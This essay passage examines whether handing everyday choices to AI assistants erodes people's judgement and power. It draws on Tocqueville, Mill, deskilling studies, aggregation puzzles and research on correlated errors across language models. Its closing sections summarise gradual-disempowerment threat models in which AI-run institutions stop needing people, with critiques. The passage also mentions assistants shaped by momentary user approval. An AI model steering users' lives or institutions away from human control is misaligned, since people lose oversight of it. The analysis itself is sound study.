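Several recent writers have applied these arguments to AI. In 2026 the Cosmos Institute, which funds technologists and runs seminars on AI and human flourishing, published *Greatness and the Machine*. The essay imagines a journalist called Elena who starts using an assistant to summarise long documents and sharpen her interview questions, and gradually comes to use it by default. She files stories faster and her editor is delighted, but she no longer finds her own angle, and her rivals are asking the same assistant. The essay distinguishes *agency*, the ability to get things done, from *autonomy*, the ability to frame a question and reason it through oneself, and Elena gains agency but loses autonomy. Her case is invented, so it illustrates the fear but isn't evidence that it will come true.

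Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, in effect replaces Mill's good despot with an AI that is far more intelligent than people and acts in their best interests. This would largely remove Mill's practical difficulty that no ruler has enough hours in the day. Krook argues that people would have to choose between following the AI and deciding for themselves with worse results. He compares their position to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints someone to run a person's life, and cites Britney Spears, who told a judge after thirteen years under one that she wanted her life back.

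But a court imposed that conservatorship and Spears objected to it. Her case is good evidence of how bad it feels to be overruled, but much weaker evidence about people who hand over choices willingly. Krook also assumes that no reward can make up for a loss of autonomy. Taken literally, this would count against letting a streaming service pick the next song, one of his own examples of a decision people already outsource. He presumably means a loss beyond some tipping point, but he does not say where it is.

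Nobody has to obey an assistant, which weakens the comparison with a despot. A manufacturer under Colbert had to use the approved process, but a woman who dislikes her agent's choice of restaurant can eat somewhere else. So Tocqueville's complaint about forced obedience does not apply to her. His worry about disuse still might, because he expected people to tolerate a guardian without being forced to, and often to regard its help as a benefit.

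Other people may have no choice about the software that affects them. Minow (2026), in *Reclaiming human freedom in an age of rising authoritarianism and artificial intelligence*, points to the growing use of AI in policing, employment, education and government, often without meaningful human oversight. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) concludes that AI will not fully govern people any time soon, but people are already "being governed with AI". The tenant with damp walls never chose the council's software and cannot switch to another, so it resembles Tocqueville's guardian much more than a personal agent does.

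Laws are also uniform, while an agent can suit each user, so it is less likely to make everyone alike but could make dependence more thorough. One of two prize essays in Cosmos Institute's *Tocqueville and Technology* observes that a personal tutor shapes a student closely but can teach only a few, while standard lessons reach millions and fit them badly. AI could shape millions of people as closely as a tutor does. The other essay points out that even a state that treats its citizens like children needs them to work, vote, administer and fight, so it has a reason to keep them fairly capable. If AI could do most of those things, the state would lose that reason. The same essay adds that a chess club will always need players, however good machines become, and expresses hope that people will keep developing their abilities in groups like that.

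### Rivals and the cost of leaving

Tocqueville feared a single guardian, whereas someone unhappy with Muse can switch to a Dot. But *Tocqueville on Servants, Servitude, and Impersonal Domination* (Halikias, 2025) shows that he had also thought about dependence where there are many masters. Tocqueville believed that competition among employers generally drove wages up, but not in large factories, because their owners combined to hold wages down and a man who had spent his life on one stage of making pins was unfit for any other work. Such a man "depends in general on the master, but not on a particular master", since he could leave his employer but could not do without one.

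Ruth could drop her agent today and go back to answering her own messages. If she waited ten years, she might have to relearn who the other parents are and how to turn people down without offending them. A rival agent would spare her that trouble, so she would be more likely to switch than to stop using agents. Competition would still let her leave a company that treated her badly, but it would help her less if every agent declined invitations too readily and she no longer trusted herself to answer them.

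Writers disagree about whether such dependence counts as servitude. Halikias contrasts Tocqueville with the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who holds that a person can be inferior only to another individual person, never to a collective or a force of nature. If Kolodny is right, Ruth's need for some agent or other does not make her inferior to anyone. It could still be a lasting loss of ability, and so count as disempowerment.

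People also depend on electricity without thinking of themselves as its servants. Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at a Californian university centre, accepts this but thinks that relying on machines for intelligence is different. In *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* (2025), he describes people who set goals but have no idea how to reach them without AI, and calls them "enslaved masters". The two kinds of dependence do differ in at least one respect, since people who know nothing about electricity can still tell when the lights have gone out, while someone who has lost her judgement about other people may not notice that her agent is offending them.

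### Wanting less to decide

A liberal can answer that some people would rather have fewer decisions to make, and that nobody should force more on them. The mother of a seriously ill child might want an agent to handle everything except her child's care. Sunstein objects to making people choose when they would rather not, and his objection would apply to her.

Mill's own principles give this answer some support. He wanted people to try out different ways of living, and a life with few small decisions could be one of them. In the final chapter of *On Liberty*, he says that an official may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because liberty means doing what one wants and the man doesn't want to fall into the water. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought that others should warn the man and let him decide. The harm that agents might do to people's judgement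 is also only a risk, so by Mill's reasoning users should hear about it and then decide for themselves.

Green disagrees. He compares choosing to depend on AI with trying to sell oneself into slavery, which others have a duty to prevent. But a user, unlike a slave, can leave by cancelling her subscription, so the comparison becomes more apt only as leaving becomes harder.

Critics may also suspect that the wish to decide less is a result of dependence. Mill thought that people who always conform can end up with no strong wishes of their own, and Green fears that recommendations will change what people want. Both can happen. But if critics treat both a user's complaints and her contentment as signs of servitude, no evidence could count against them. They need a test that does not depend on how satisfied she is, such as whether she can still change part of her life when she tries.

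The liberal answer is less convincing about public matters. If most people in a town lose the ability to judge their council, a resident who keeps it still has to live under the council the others elect.

### Servants, experts and custom

Rich families in Tocqueville's time left their meals, clothes and travel arrangements largely to servants, yet men from those families ran governments. The families still had estates, tenants and local affairs to deal with, so their example does not refute his argument. But it suggests that people can give up many household choices without harm if they get enough practice making decisions elsewhere.

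Tocqueville also approved of relying on other people for most of one's beliefs. Earlier in *Democracy in America*, he wrote that even the greatest philosopher takes a million things on trust, because anyone who examined everything would have too little time to examine anything well. He called this "a salutary servitude", since it lets people make good use of their freedom. His reasoning is close to Whitehead's. But he worried that this reliance could go too far in a democracy, where public opinion could leave people very little to judge for themselves.

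The Cosmos Institute's essay tries to separate good dependence from bad by its purpose. A good teacher prepares students to set their own questions, whereas a tutelary power does not try to end people's need for it. This distinction fits teachers, but a plumber's customers will always need him and are no less free for it. Mill's treatment of custom is more useful. He regarded traditions as evidence of what other people had learned from experience, and objected only to following them without asking whether they suited one's own character and circumstances. A person can treat an agent's suggestions the same way, at least when she has reason to think about them.

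Mill's remarks on juries suggest which decisions people need to practise. He thought lower-middle-class Englishmen who served on juries and in parish offices gained a wider range of ideas than men who had only done clerical work or sold goods over a counter. They had to weigh interests other than their own, often alongside people with more experience of public questions, and Mill believed this did them good even if they did it rarely. If he was right, the kind of decision matters more than how often it comes up. Ruth could choose detergent every day for forty years without getting this practice. She would get it by discussing with the other parents whether the school should merge two classes, but not if her agent replied for her with a polite non-answer.

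## Whether practice in small decisions prepares people for large ones

Tocqueville's premise that making small decisions keeps people able to make large ones is a causal claim, so researchers can test it. Some have given people more decisions to make and looked for changes elsewhere in their lives. Others have studied how well people who had left part of their work to a machine managed without it.

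### Juries and voting

Mill's belief that jury service educates citizens is fairly easy to check in the United States, where courts record who served and counties record who voted. Gastil, Deess and colleagues (2008), in *Jury Service and Electoral Participation*, matched the two sets of records for 13,237 jurors in eight counties. People who serve on juries may differ from people who don't, so the researchers compared jurors who had deliberated with jurors who had not, either because they were spare jurors or because the defendant changed his plea during the trial. Jurors have little influence over whether they deliberate, and the researchers also took account of how often each had voted before.

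Deliberating as a juror in a criminal trial raised later voting by 4 to 7% among people who had previously voted less than half the time, according to the University of Washington's *Another Reason to Embrace Jury Duty* (2011). Voting did not change among people who already voted regularly. Hans, Gastil and Feller (2014), in *Deliberative Democracy and the American Civil Jury*, describe the gain as similar to that from taking a civics class.

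Civil juries, which settle disputes such as claims for damages, produced no overall gain in voting. This fits poorly with Tocqueville's claim that the civil jury in particular prepares people for free institutions. However, when Hans and colleagues reanalysed the civil cases, they found more voting among people whose jury had twelve members or had to reach a unanimous verdict. They suggest that jurors who need only a majority can bargain over a sum of money and outvote anyone who disagrees, which may be less demanding than arguing until everyone is convinced.

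The main result appeared in only one of four groups, the infrequent voters on criminal juries. If jury service had no effect, four separate tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one apparent effect about 19% of the time. But the same team had already found a gain among roughly 800 criminal jurors in a single county, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The civil-jury findings are weaker because the researchers found them by subdividing data that had shown no overall effect.

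An article from NACM, the American association of court managers, also reports that voting rose more among jurors whose jury deadlocked than among those who reached a verdict. If so, people benefit from arguing a case through even when they don't reach a decision. By contrast, someone who approves her agent's proposals makes many decisions without arguing about any of them.

These studies measured whether people voted, not how well they judged the candidates. Gastil and colleagues also interviewed twelve jurors, nine of whom connected jury service with voting before the interviewer had mentioned civic duty. They tended to describe both as responsibilities, so deliberating may have strengthened their sense of duty without improving their judgement. The results give some support to Mill's view that one kind of public decision prepares people for another. But a criminal verdict is not a small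 decision, so the results provide little evidence about whether minor choices, such as which detergent to buy, prepare people for large ones.

### Meetings at a factory

A sewing worker's decision about how many pieces to finish in a week is closer to Tocqueville's "little things". *Participatory practices at work change attitudes and behavior toward societal authority* (Wu and Paluck, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,752 workers, nearly all of them women, at a textile factory in China. The factory's 65 work groups normally began each day with a 20-minute meeting in which the supervisor lectured them and set each worker's target. In randomly chosen groups, the researchers changed one meeting a week for six weeks so that the supervisor kept quiet while the workers discussed problems, and each worker then announced her own target. The other groups kept their usual meetings, with a researcher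 watching.

Four weeks after the last meeting, workers who had taken part in the discussions were less inclined than those in the other groups to agree that people should obey authority without question (an average of 3.87 against 4.23 on a six-point scale). They also reported more interest in politics (4.06 against 3.80) and slightly more involvement in family and social life (4.54 against 4.41). The meetings gave them hardly any new information about their work, so the change probably came from who spoke at the meetings.

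Wu and Paluck repeated the experiment with 172 administrative staff at an American university, who were much less deferential to begin with. Deference fell again, by an estimated 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, but the sample was so small that the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice that.

This is some of the best evidence for Tocqueville's third step, because the researchers assigned groups at random and the workers' small decisions had nothing to do with politics. Its main weakness is that the workers described their own attitudes and behaviour, in surveys collected by the same researchers who ran the factory meetings. A worker whom they had encouraged to speak her mind for six weeks may have felt freer to criticise authority on their survey, even if her opinion of authority had not changed. Nobody observed whether the workers later behaved differently,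 and four weeks is a short time.

In the meetings, workers both made a choice and spoke up about it in front of colleagues and a boss. If speaking up, rather than choosing, caused the change, Ruth loses no such practice when her agent picks a detergent. She may lose some when it answers a colleague who wants to swap shifts, because she would otherwise have had to negotiate.

### Choices in a nursing home

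*The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (Langer and Rodin, 1976) reports an experiment that gave residents of a Connecticut nursing home small private choices. Langer and Rodin suspected that many nursing-home residents were frail partly because they had almost nothing to decide. The administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves, and they received some choices and a plant to look after. Residents on another floor were told that the staff were responsible for them, and the staff looked after their plants. Questionnaires and observations afterwards showed that the first group had become more alert, active and content than the second.

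The evidence was thin. According to the entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* in the World Database of Happiness, only 45 residents, about half, answered the questions about happiness. Over four weeks, their average rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the floor with more choices and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the other floor. The gap between the two groups therefore grew by 0.49 points, but it was already 0.32 points before the experiment began.

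The study became famous for its 1977 follow-up, in which Rodin and Langer reported that after eighteen months 7 of the 47 residents on the first floor had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the second. They gave the difference a *z*-score of 3.14, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large about twice in a thousand times. A year later they published a correction, which Hall quotes in *Hotels and houseplants*. The correct *z*-score was 1.73, which corresponds to about eight times in a hundred, above the usual threshold of five for statistical significance. Hall estimates that other papers have cited the follow-up more than 900 times and the correction perhaps three times.

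Hall concludes that the choices had no true effect on mortality, but the corrected figure does not show that either, since a study of 91 people could easily miss a real effect. His more damaging objection is that the researchers assigned whole floors to each treatment, so a kinder nurse or sunnier rooms on one floor could have produced the entire difference. The psychologist James Coyne, whose criticisms appear in McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month’s LeadingAge conference?*, regards the experiment as typical of a period when psychologists ran striking studies with small samples and loose controls.

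Later studies did not remove the doubt. Banziger and Roush reported benefits in 1983 from giving residents a bird feeder to look after. According to the World Database's entry *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)*, they divided 40 people into three groups, and the group with the feeders also heard a message about making their own decisions. The residents may have benefited from the message, the responsibility or having birds to watch.

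In another experiment, Richard Schulz arranged for students to visit people in a retirement home. Residents who could decide when the visits happened did better than those whose visitors came at random, but so did residents who only knew in advance when to expect someone. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa reported in a 1978 follow-up that both of these groups had declined sharply after the visits ended. Control over the visits had not given residents a lasting ability to cope.

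Even if Langer and Rodin were right, their experiment is less relevant to Ruth than to someone whose agent or family runs nearly everything for her. The residents they studied started with almost no decisions to make because an institution had taken the rest away. Ruth makes dozens of choices a day at work and at home, and she chose to stop making the one about detergent.

### Skills that automation leaves unused

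Mill's comparison of mental powers to muscles suggests that any mental exercise strengthens the mind in general. Adrian Owen and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Putting brain training to the test* (2010), in which 11,430 people practised mental tasks online for six weeks. They improved at the tasks they practised, but the researchers found no evidence that they improved at others, even closely related ones. So practice in small decisions probably helps with large ones only where both require the same ability. Studies of automation suggest which abilities those might be.

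Airline pilots had left much of their flying to computers long before anyone had a personal agent. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the automation they could use. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, though many said they rarely practised these skills. They had more trouble with the mental tasks, such as keeping track of where the plane was without a map display, working out the next step in the route and recognising that an instrument had failed.

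The researchers had not tested the same pilots earlier in their careers, so they could not show that automation had caused the weaknesses. But they also asked the pilots during the flights what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. Offloading can free mental capacity, as the experiments with saved computer files found, but these pilots seem to have used some of it to think about things unrelated to the flight they were supposed to be supervising.

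*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors' performance without AI before and after they began using it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that marks suspicious areas on the screen, but used it in only some examinations. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

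A fall of six percentage points is large when a missed growth can be fatal. But the researchers did not assign patients at random to the earlier or later period, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors were also busier, and a doctor in a hurry may miss more. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. If the AI was responsible, the doctors may have lost the habit of searching the whole picture because they had come to expect a mark on the screen. Three months seems too short for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like.

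### Learning with AI and then working without it

Randomised trials can rule out many of these other explanations. Most of the trials that had people use AI and then tested them without it involved people who were learning something new.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practising mathematics. Some classes used only their books and notes. Others had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that would answer any question, and others had a version, designed with teachers' help, that gave hints instead of solutions. Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than those with only books and notes, and students with the hints solved 127% more. All the students then sat an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the book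 group, while those who had received hints scored about the same as the book group.

The students with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. This may be more serious than their lower marks, because a student who knows she has fallen behind can ask for help.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among adults. They asked 52 software developers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the developers who had the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The developers with the assistant finished the tasks only about two minutes faster on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

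The developers who used the assistant and did well in the quiz tended to ask it to explain how the code worked, while those who did badly mostly let it write the code for them. There were few developers, and they were not randomly assigned to these approaches, so better developers may simply have been more likely to ask for explanations. Still, the result agrees with the one from Turkey, where students who received hints and had to work out the rest did no worse than the book group.

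Both trials measured how much people learned, so they do not show that people lose skills they already have. Ruth had been replying to invitations for twenty years before she got an agent, and she would probably remember how after a year without practice. Her children, though, may never learn to turn someone down kindly if agents answer their friends for them from the age of twelve, and they would have no earlier ability to compare themselves with. The trials were also short, and both tested skills where answers can be marked right or wrong.

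### Which losses matter

Most people lose no power by forgetting long division, as long as they can still tell when an answer is absurd. A diner who cannot divide £164 by four can use her phone. But if she types an extra nought and the phone shows £410, she needs a rough sense of what a quarter of £164 should be, or she will ask her friends for ten times too much. A driver who relies on navigation software can likewise forget how to plan a route, provided she would notice that she was heading for the wrong Newcastle.

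The pilots had kept their skill at controlling the plane but were weaker at recognising failures. The doctors may have become worse at spotting growths that nobody had marked, and the developers did worst at finding errors. The tasks differ and the studies are mixed, but they all suggest that the ability to notice a problem deserves more concern than the ability to carry out a procedure. Noticing a problem also prompts a person to use her right to override an agent.

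Suppose Ruth's agent occasionally sends a reply that offends someone, and she has a probability *q* of noticing each one. On average, an equally good agent will have sent 1/*q* such replies by the time she first notices one, so it can offend more people if she pays less attention. If she notices one in four, she finds out after about four. If she has stopped paying attention to how people respond and notices only one in fifty, she finds out after about fifty, and by then the other parents may have stopped writing.

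Defenders of automation can answer that another machine could notice such problems. Spelling checkers catch mistakes that their users would miss, and a second agent could warn Ruth that her invitations have fallen by half. This would work well for problems that someone can describe in advance. It is less reliable when she no longer likes how part of her life is going, since only she can decide what counts as going wrong. A warning about fewer invitations is useful if she wants company and a nuisance if she has been longing for quiet evenings.

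A loss of skill that is harmless in one person can also be harmful when a whole group shares it. If one councillor cannot judge whether a software-written summary of residents' letters is fair, a colleague may be able to, but if no councillor can, the council depends entirely on the software. A town therefore needs enough residents who are good at scrutinising the council and whom others will listen to, though not every resident needs that skill.

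### What nobody has measured

No study has yet followed people who hand over trivial personal choices for years and tested how they vote, choose careers or deal with a family crisis. Agents that could take over so many choices are too new for anyone to have observed their long-term effects. Existing experiments lasted weeks or months, and most studies of automation concern skilled work, where mistakes are easier to define than in a person's life.

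Comparing people who use agents with people who don't would not settle the question, because people who already find decisions exhausting may be keener to get an agent and would make worse decisions than others with or without one. A better study would offer free agents to a randomly chosen half of a large group and follow everyone for several years. Even then, an effect as small as the one juries had on voting would be hard to detect. The researchers would need roughly 2,400 people in each half to have an 80% chance of finding a four-percentage-point difference in turnout. Many people in the other half would also probably buy their own agents.

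They could learn more from a direct test than from turnout. After three years, they could ask people in both halves to run one part of their lives, such as their friendships or their money, without an agent for a month, and to change something about it that they disliked. If the people who had used agents took a few days longer to start and then did as well as everyone else, they would have lost only practice. Tocqueville's fear would look much better founded if many of them could not name anything they wanted to change, while their friends could name several things.

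## How harmless steps can add up to a harmful total

Until someone runs a long trial of personal agents, the erosion claim has to rely partly on reasoning about how small handovers combine. Harmless things often add up to something harmless. If agents kept buying the wrong detergent for a million households, each household might lose £3 a year. The total would be £3 million, but no household would have lost anything it cared about.

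Defenders of automation cannot conclude that the total is harmless because each part is, just as being able to lift every brick in a house doesn't mean being able to lift the house. Critics, however, need to explain how the harm builds up, because many small handovers do not necessarily amount to a large one. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have proposed several mechanisms, each of which works only under certain conditions.

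### Harms too small to notice

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each used to inflict severe pain on one victim. In a new arrangement, each torturer presses a button that slightly increases the current to all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Sanchez (2014) quotes this new arrangement in *Harrassment, Racism, & "Harmless Torturers"*.

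If one press adds a thousandth of a severe pain to each of a thousand people, each torturer still causes as much pain in total as he used to. If he counts his effect on each person as zero because it is so small, he leaves out all the pain he causes.

Parfit used another case, which Shrader-Frechette (1987) discusses, to argue that a change too small to feel can still affect how much someone suffers. People have collected a hundred pints of water for a thousand thirsty, wounded men, and 900 more people can each add a pint. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little to notice. If none of these additions eased a man's thirst, it would be as bad with a full pint as with a tenth of one. So at least some of them must help, although he can't tell which.

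Parfit also offered an explanation that does not depend on hidden harms. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (2021) recounts his argument that if no single torturer harms anyone, we must judge what the torturers do together. The same chapter describes one person whose button gives an imperceptible shock to each of a thousand people. If nobody else adds to the shocks, there is no group to judge, so anyone who thinks pressing the button is wrong has to count the tiny harms to each person.

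This affects who is responsible for the results of delegation. A million users who each let an agent pick a restaurant are like the thousand torturers, though without their malice, and each can say her own choice changed almost nothing. The company that decides how the agent ranks restaurants is more like the person with the single button, because it can measure the whole effect and change it with one decision.

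Harm builds up in this way only if each handover does some damage and the damage accumulates, as it might with Ruth's declined invitations but not with her detergent.

### Steps that each look worth taking

Warren Quinn's paper *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990) is about a man who harms himself through a series of choices that each seem sensible. He agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. In the terms White (2017) quotes, its dial runs from 0 to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never move down.

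The offer looks good every week, since he gets $10,000 for a change he cannot feel. If he always accepts, he will have $10 million after 1,000 weeks, or about nineteen years, and will be in so much pain that he would gladly return the money to go back to zero. He can know this from the start, because at the beginning of each week he may try any setting before the dial returns to where it was.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the general problem as a series of choices that serve someone badly even though each seems to serve her well. Quinn thought the problem was common, writing that "most of us are like him in one way or another" (quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, 2013).

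His solution was for the man to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. If he chose 50, he would end up with $500,000 and little pain. When he got there, setting 51 would still look better than 50, so he would have to stick to his plan even though he would then prefer to go on. Ruth could similarly decide that her agent will never answer the school, however much time that would save her.

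Quinn's puzzle depends on the man being unable to go back. Ruth can start handling her own messages again in any week, though this may become harder if she gets out of practice. But the man has the advantage of being able to feel setting 1,000 before he accepts the first payment, while Ruth has no quick way to find out what ten years of delegation would be like.

### Options that disappear

Ruth might also find that someone else has removed her option to go back. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) describes a railway that served Ithaca, New York, in the 1950s. The trains were slow and uncomfortable but ran in all weather, so people took them only when they couldn't drive, fly or take the bus. The line did not earn enough to continue, and the company closed it in May 1959, which dismayed these occasional passengers.

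Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca, called this "the tyranny of small decisions" in a 1966 essay of that name. In his example, each traveller decided only how to make one journey, but the railway used the sum of those decisions to decide whether to run trains at all. A hundred customers can each choose the bus without wanting their combined choices to leave the town without trains.

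Suppose the train line cost $50,000 a year to run, and 5,000 residents each took it once a year, in a snowstorm, for $4. It would earn $20,000 and close. But if each resident would have paid $15 a year to know the train was there, the service was worth $75,000 to them. They would lose a service worth more than it cost because nobody sold the assurance of having a train separately from the journeys. Kahn proposed asking people what they would have pledged to keep the service, and thought he would have pledged more than he spent on tickets.

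The town council could make the same mistake. Suppose it staffs a counter where residents can ask about their letters in person. Once most residents have agents that file requests online, visits fall from fifty a day to five, and closing the counter looks like an easy way to save money. If the council closes it, the tenant with damp walls loses the one place where she could have explained that the whole building was affected, even if she has never used an agent.

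This can happen only to options that cost money to maintain and that people value more than their everyday use suggests. A closure is not always a loss, since residents might have pledged less than the counter cost. A town can avoid the problem by asking residents directly and paying for the counter out of taxes, if someone raises the question before the counter closes.

### A slight lean repeated a million times

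Errors that go in different directions mostly cancel out, while errors that go in the same direction add up. Suppose an assistant makes *N* choices, and each misses what its user would have wanted by some amount in one direction or the other. Let *s*² be the variance of each miss, a measure of how large the misses tend to be, and let *r* be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the total is

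*N* · *s*² · (1 + (*N* − 1) · *r*).

The first part, *N* · *s*², comes from the choices taken separately. The rest comes from pairs of choices. A million choices form about 500 billion pairs, so even a tiny correlation between choices has a large effect.

If *s* = 1 and the misses are unrelated (*r* = 0), the standard deviation of the total over a million choices is 1,000, or a thousandth per choice. If *r* is only 0.01, it is about 100,000, so the total is typically a hundred times as far off, although each individual choice is no worse. At that correlation, the links between pairs of misses add more to the variance of the total than the separate misses do after about a hundred choices.

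Suppose a million shoppers do not care which of two soaps they get. If their AI agents choose independently and at random, each soap will sell very close to 500,000 bars. If the shoppers instead share an assistant that gives one soap to 55% of them, the correlation between their purchases is only 0.01. Any two shoppers would have the same soap 50.5% of the time instead of 50%, a difference too small for them to notice. But the maker of the other soap would lose 50,000 sales, a tenth of its business.

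An assistant that serves millions of people makes policy, meaning a general rule for a whole class of cases, even if each case is trivial. Suppose an agent handled five invitations a month for each of 10 million users, and an update made it one percentage point more likely to decline. A typical user would miss one extra event about every twenty months. Across all users, the agent would decline 500,000 more invitations a month, and an engineer might have made the update just to make replies sound less eager.

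Advertising, fashion and guidebooks made people's choices more alike long before AI did, and an agent with detailed information about its user might make her choices less like other people's. A shared tendency can also be an improvement, for instance if every agent becomes a little better at spotting fraud. So the calculation supports the erosion claim only if agents' choices tend in the same direction more than people's own choices would have, and only where people care about something that depends on the total.

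Competition between AI companies would help if their products made different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same ones. In one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, even when they came from different companies.

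Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market using real CVs. Twenty firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants they ranked highest. If the firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Presumably some of those applicants were unsuited to the job, and careful human recruiters would all have rejected them too. Kim and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which applicants as a whole can benefit when firms use the same system, because those who get offers have more to choose from and firms still hire about as many people.

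Newer measurements support this. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. On their scale, 0 means that two models share wrong answers no more than chance would predict. Pairs whose writing had the most similar underlying patterns averaged 0.17 and the least similar pairs averaged 0.09, so choosing dissimilar models roughly halved the overlap but did not remove it.

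Asking several models and taking a vote may therefore help less than expected. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but wrong answers sometimes won the vote. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models also shared some confident errors, though it compared them on only 46 questions and one of its tests was not statistically significant.

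These studies did not measure the *r* in the formula, because they used exam questions and job applications rather than matters of taste. But a correlation of only 0.01 is enough to shift a market, so given these figures, it is unsafe to assume that the leanings of agents from rival companies will cancel out.

### Good advice that leads to more delegation

The calculation treats the number of delegated choices as fixed, but delegation may encourage more delegation. When an agent gives someone a good answer, she learns that it is reliable and that her own effort added little. She asks it sooner the next time and gets less practice, which makes asking even more attractive. She comes to depend on the agent because its advice is good, and would go back to thinking for herself if it were bad.

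Defenders can reply that people have always relied on maps, calculators and friends who know about wine, and hardly anyone regrets it. But a general assistant can answer almost any question about what to do next, so its scope has no obvious limit, while a map only helps people find their way. An assistant's mistakes may also be harder to notice than those of a bad map, which a driver learns not to trust after ending up in the wrong town. Developers train assistants partly on what people approve of at the time, and a person can approve of a year's worth of replies before she notices that she dislikes their combined effect on her life.

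One user who described this loop in 2026 put the chance that successful delegation reinforces itself at about 80%, but the chance that it leads to meaningful long-term disempowerment, rather than ordinary, useful offloading, at only about 40%. These are one person's guesses from personal experience, but there is good reason for the second estimate to be lower.

Delegation can encourage more delegation and still come to a stop. Suppose Ruth hands over ten kinds of choice, and her satisfaction leads her to hand over five more, and so on, with each round half the size of the one before. She will hand over about twenty in total. Delegation would spread to everything only if each round were at least as large as the last. It might slow down because the easiest choices go first, or because she enjoys making some of the rest. Even if it did spread to everything, she would lose power only if she could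 not take back the choices she cared about.

As a precaution, the writer drafts an answer to important questions before asking the assistant. This takes time, and the draft is usually worse than the assistant's answer, but it keeps up the practice that the loop would otherwise remove.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Someone who keeps her own judgement can still lose power if nobody needs it any more. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well largely because these systems could not run without people. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but also by being necessary. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has a reason to educate its citizens and avoid enraging them, whether or not it holds elections.

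In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, people would lose their main source of income and with it much of their influence as workers and consumers. A state that taxed AI companies instead of workers might resemble the oil-rich states that can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on them for taxes. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated forces would not have to worry about such a refusal.

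People could lose self-government even if no AI system seeks power. Companies and governments adopt AI because it is cheaper or better, and those that hold back fall behind their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one part of society would reliably protect people from the others. State support for people who had lost their wages, for example, would make them more dependent on a state that needed them less.

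Personal agents could play a small part in this. Retailers try to please shoppers because shoppers decide what to buy. If Ruth's agent chooses her groceries, the shops still need her money but have less reason to care what she thinks of them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) links individual disempowerment to this larger process, because people who no longer take part in important systems have fewer ways to act on their values.

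*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models the argument about lost leverage mathematically. In the model, an AI gains less from trading with people as it comes to depend on them less, and eventually gains nothing. Institutions can still protect people by penalising the AI for conflict, but only while the penalty and the AI's remaining dependence on people together outweigh the share of resources people need. A fixed penalty protects people less as the AI becomes more productive, just as a £15 million fine matters less to a company that earns £10 billion than to one that earns £100 million. Laws that stayed binding after people had lost their leverage would protect them, but that protection would depend entirely on whoever enforced the laws.

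Critics dispute several steps. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that wages might disappear but points out that people would still own companies, land and other capital, and could tax any income that AI systems earned. He thinks this would concentrate power in a few owners and officials rather than take it away from everyone. If AI systems reliably did what people wanted, he sees no reason why those few would let themselves be pushed aside, since their own AI advisers would warn them. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

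This is a serious objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. But if power moved to a few dozen owners of AI companies, nearly everyone else, including the tenant with damp walls, would still have suffered the loss that the erosion claim describes.

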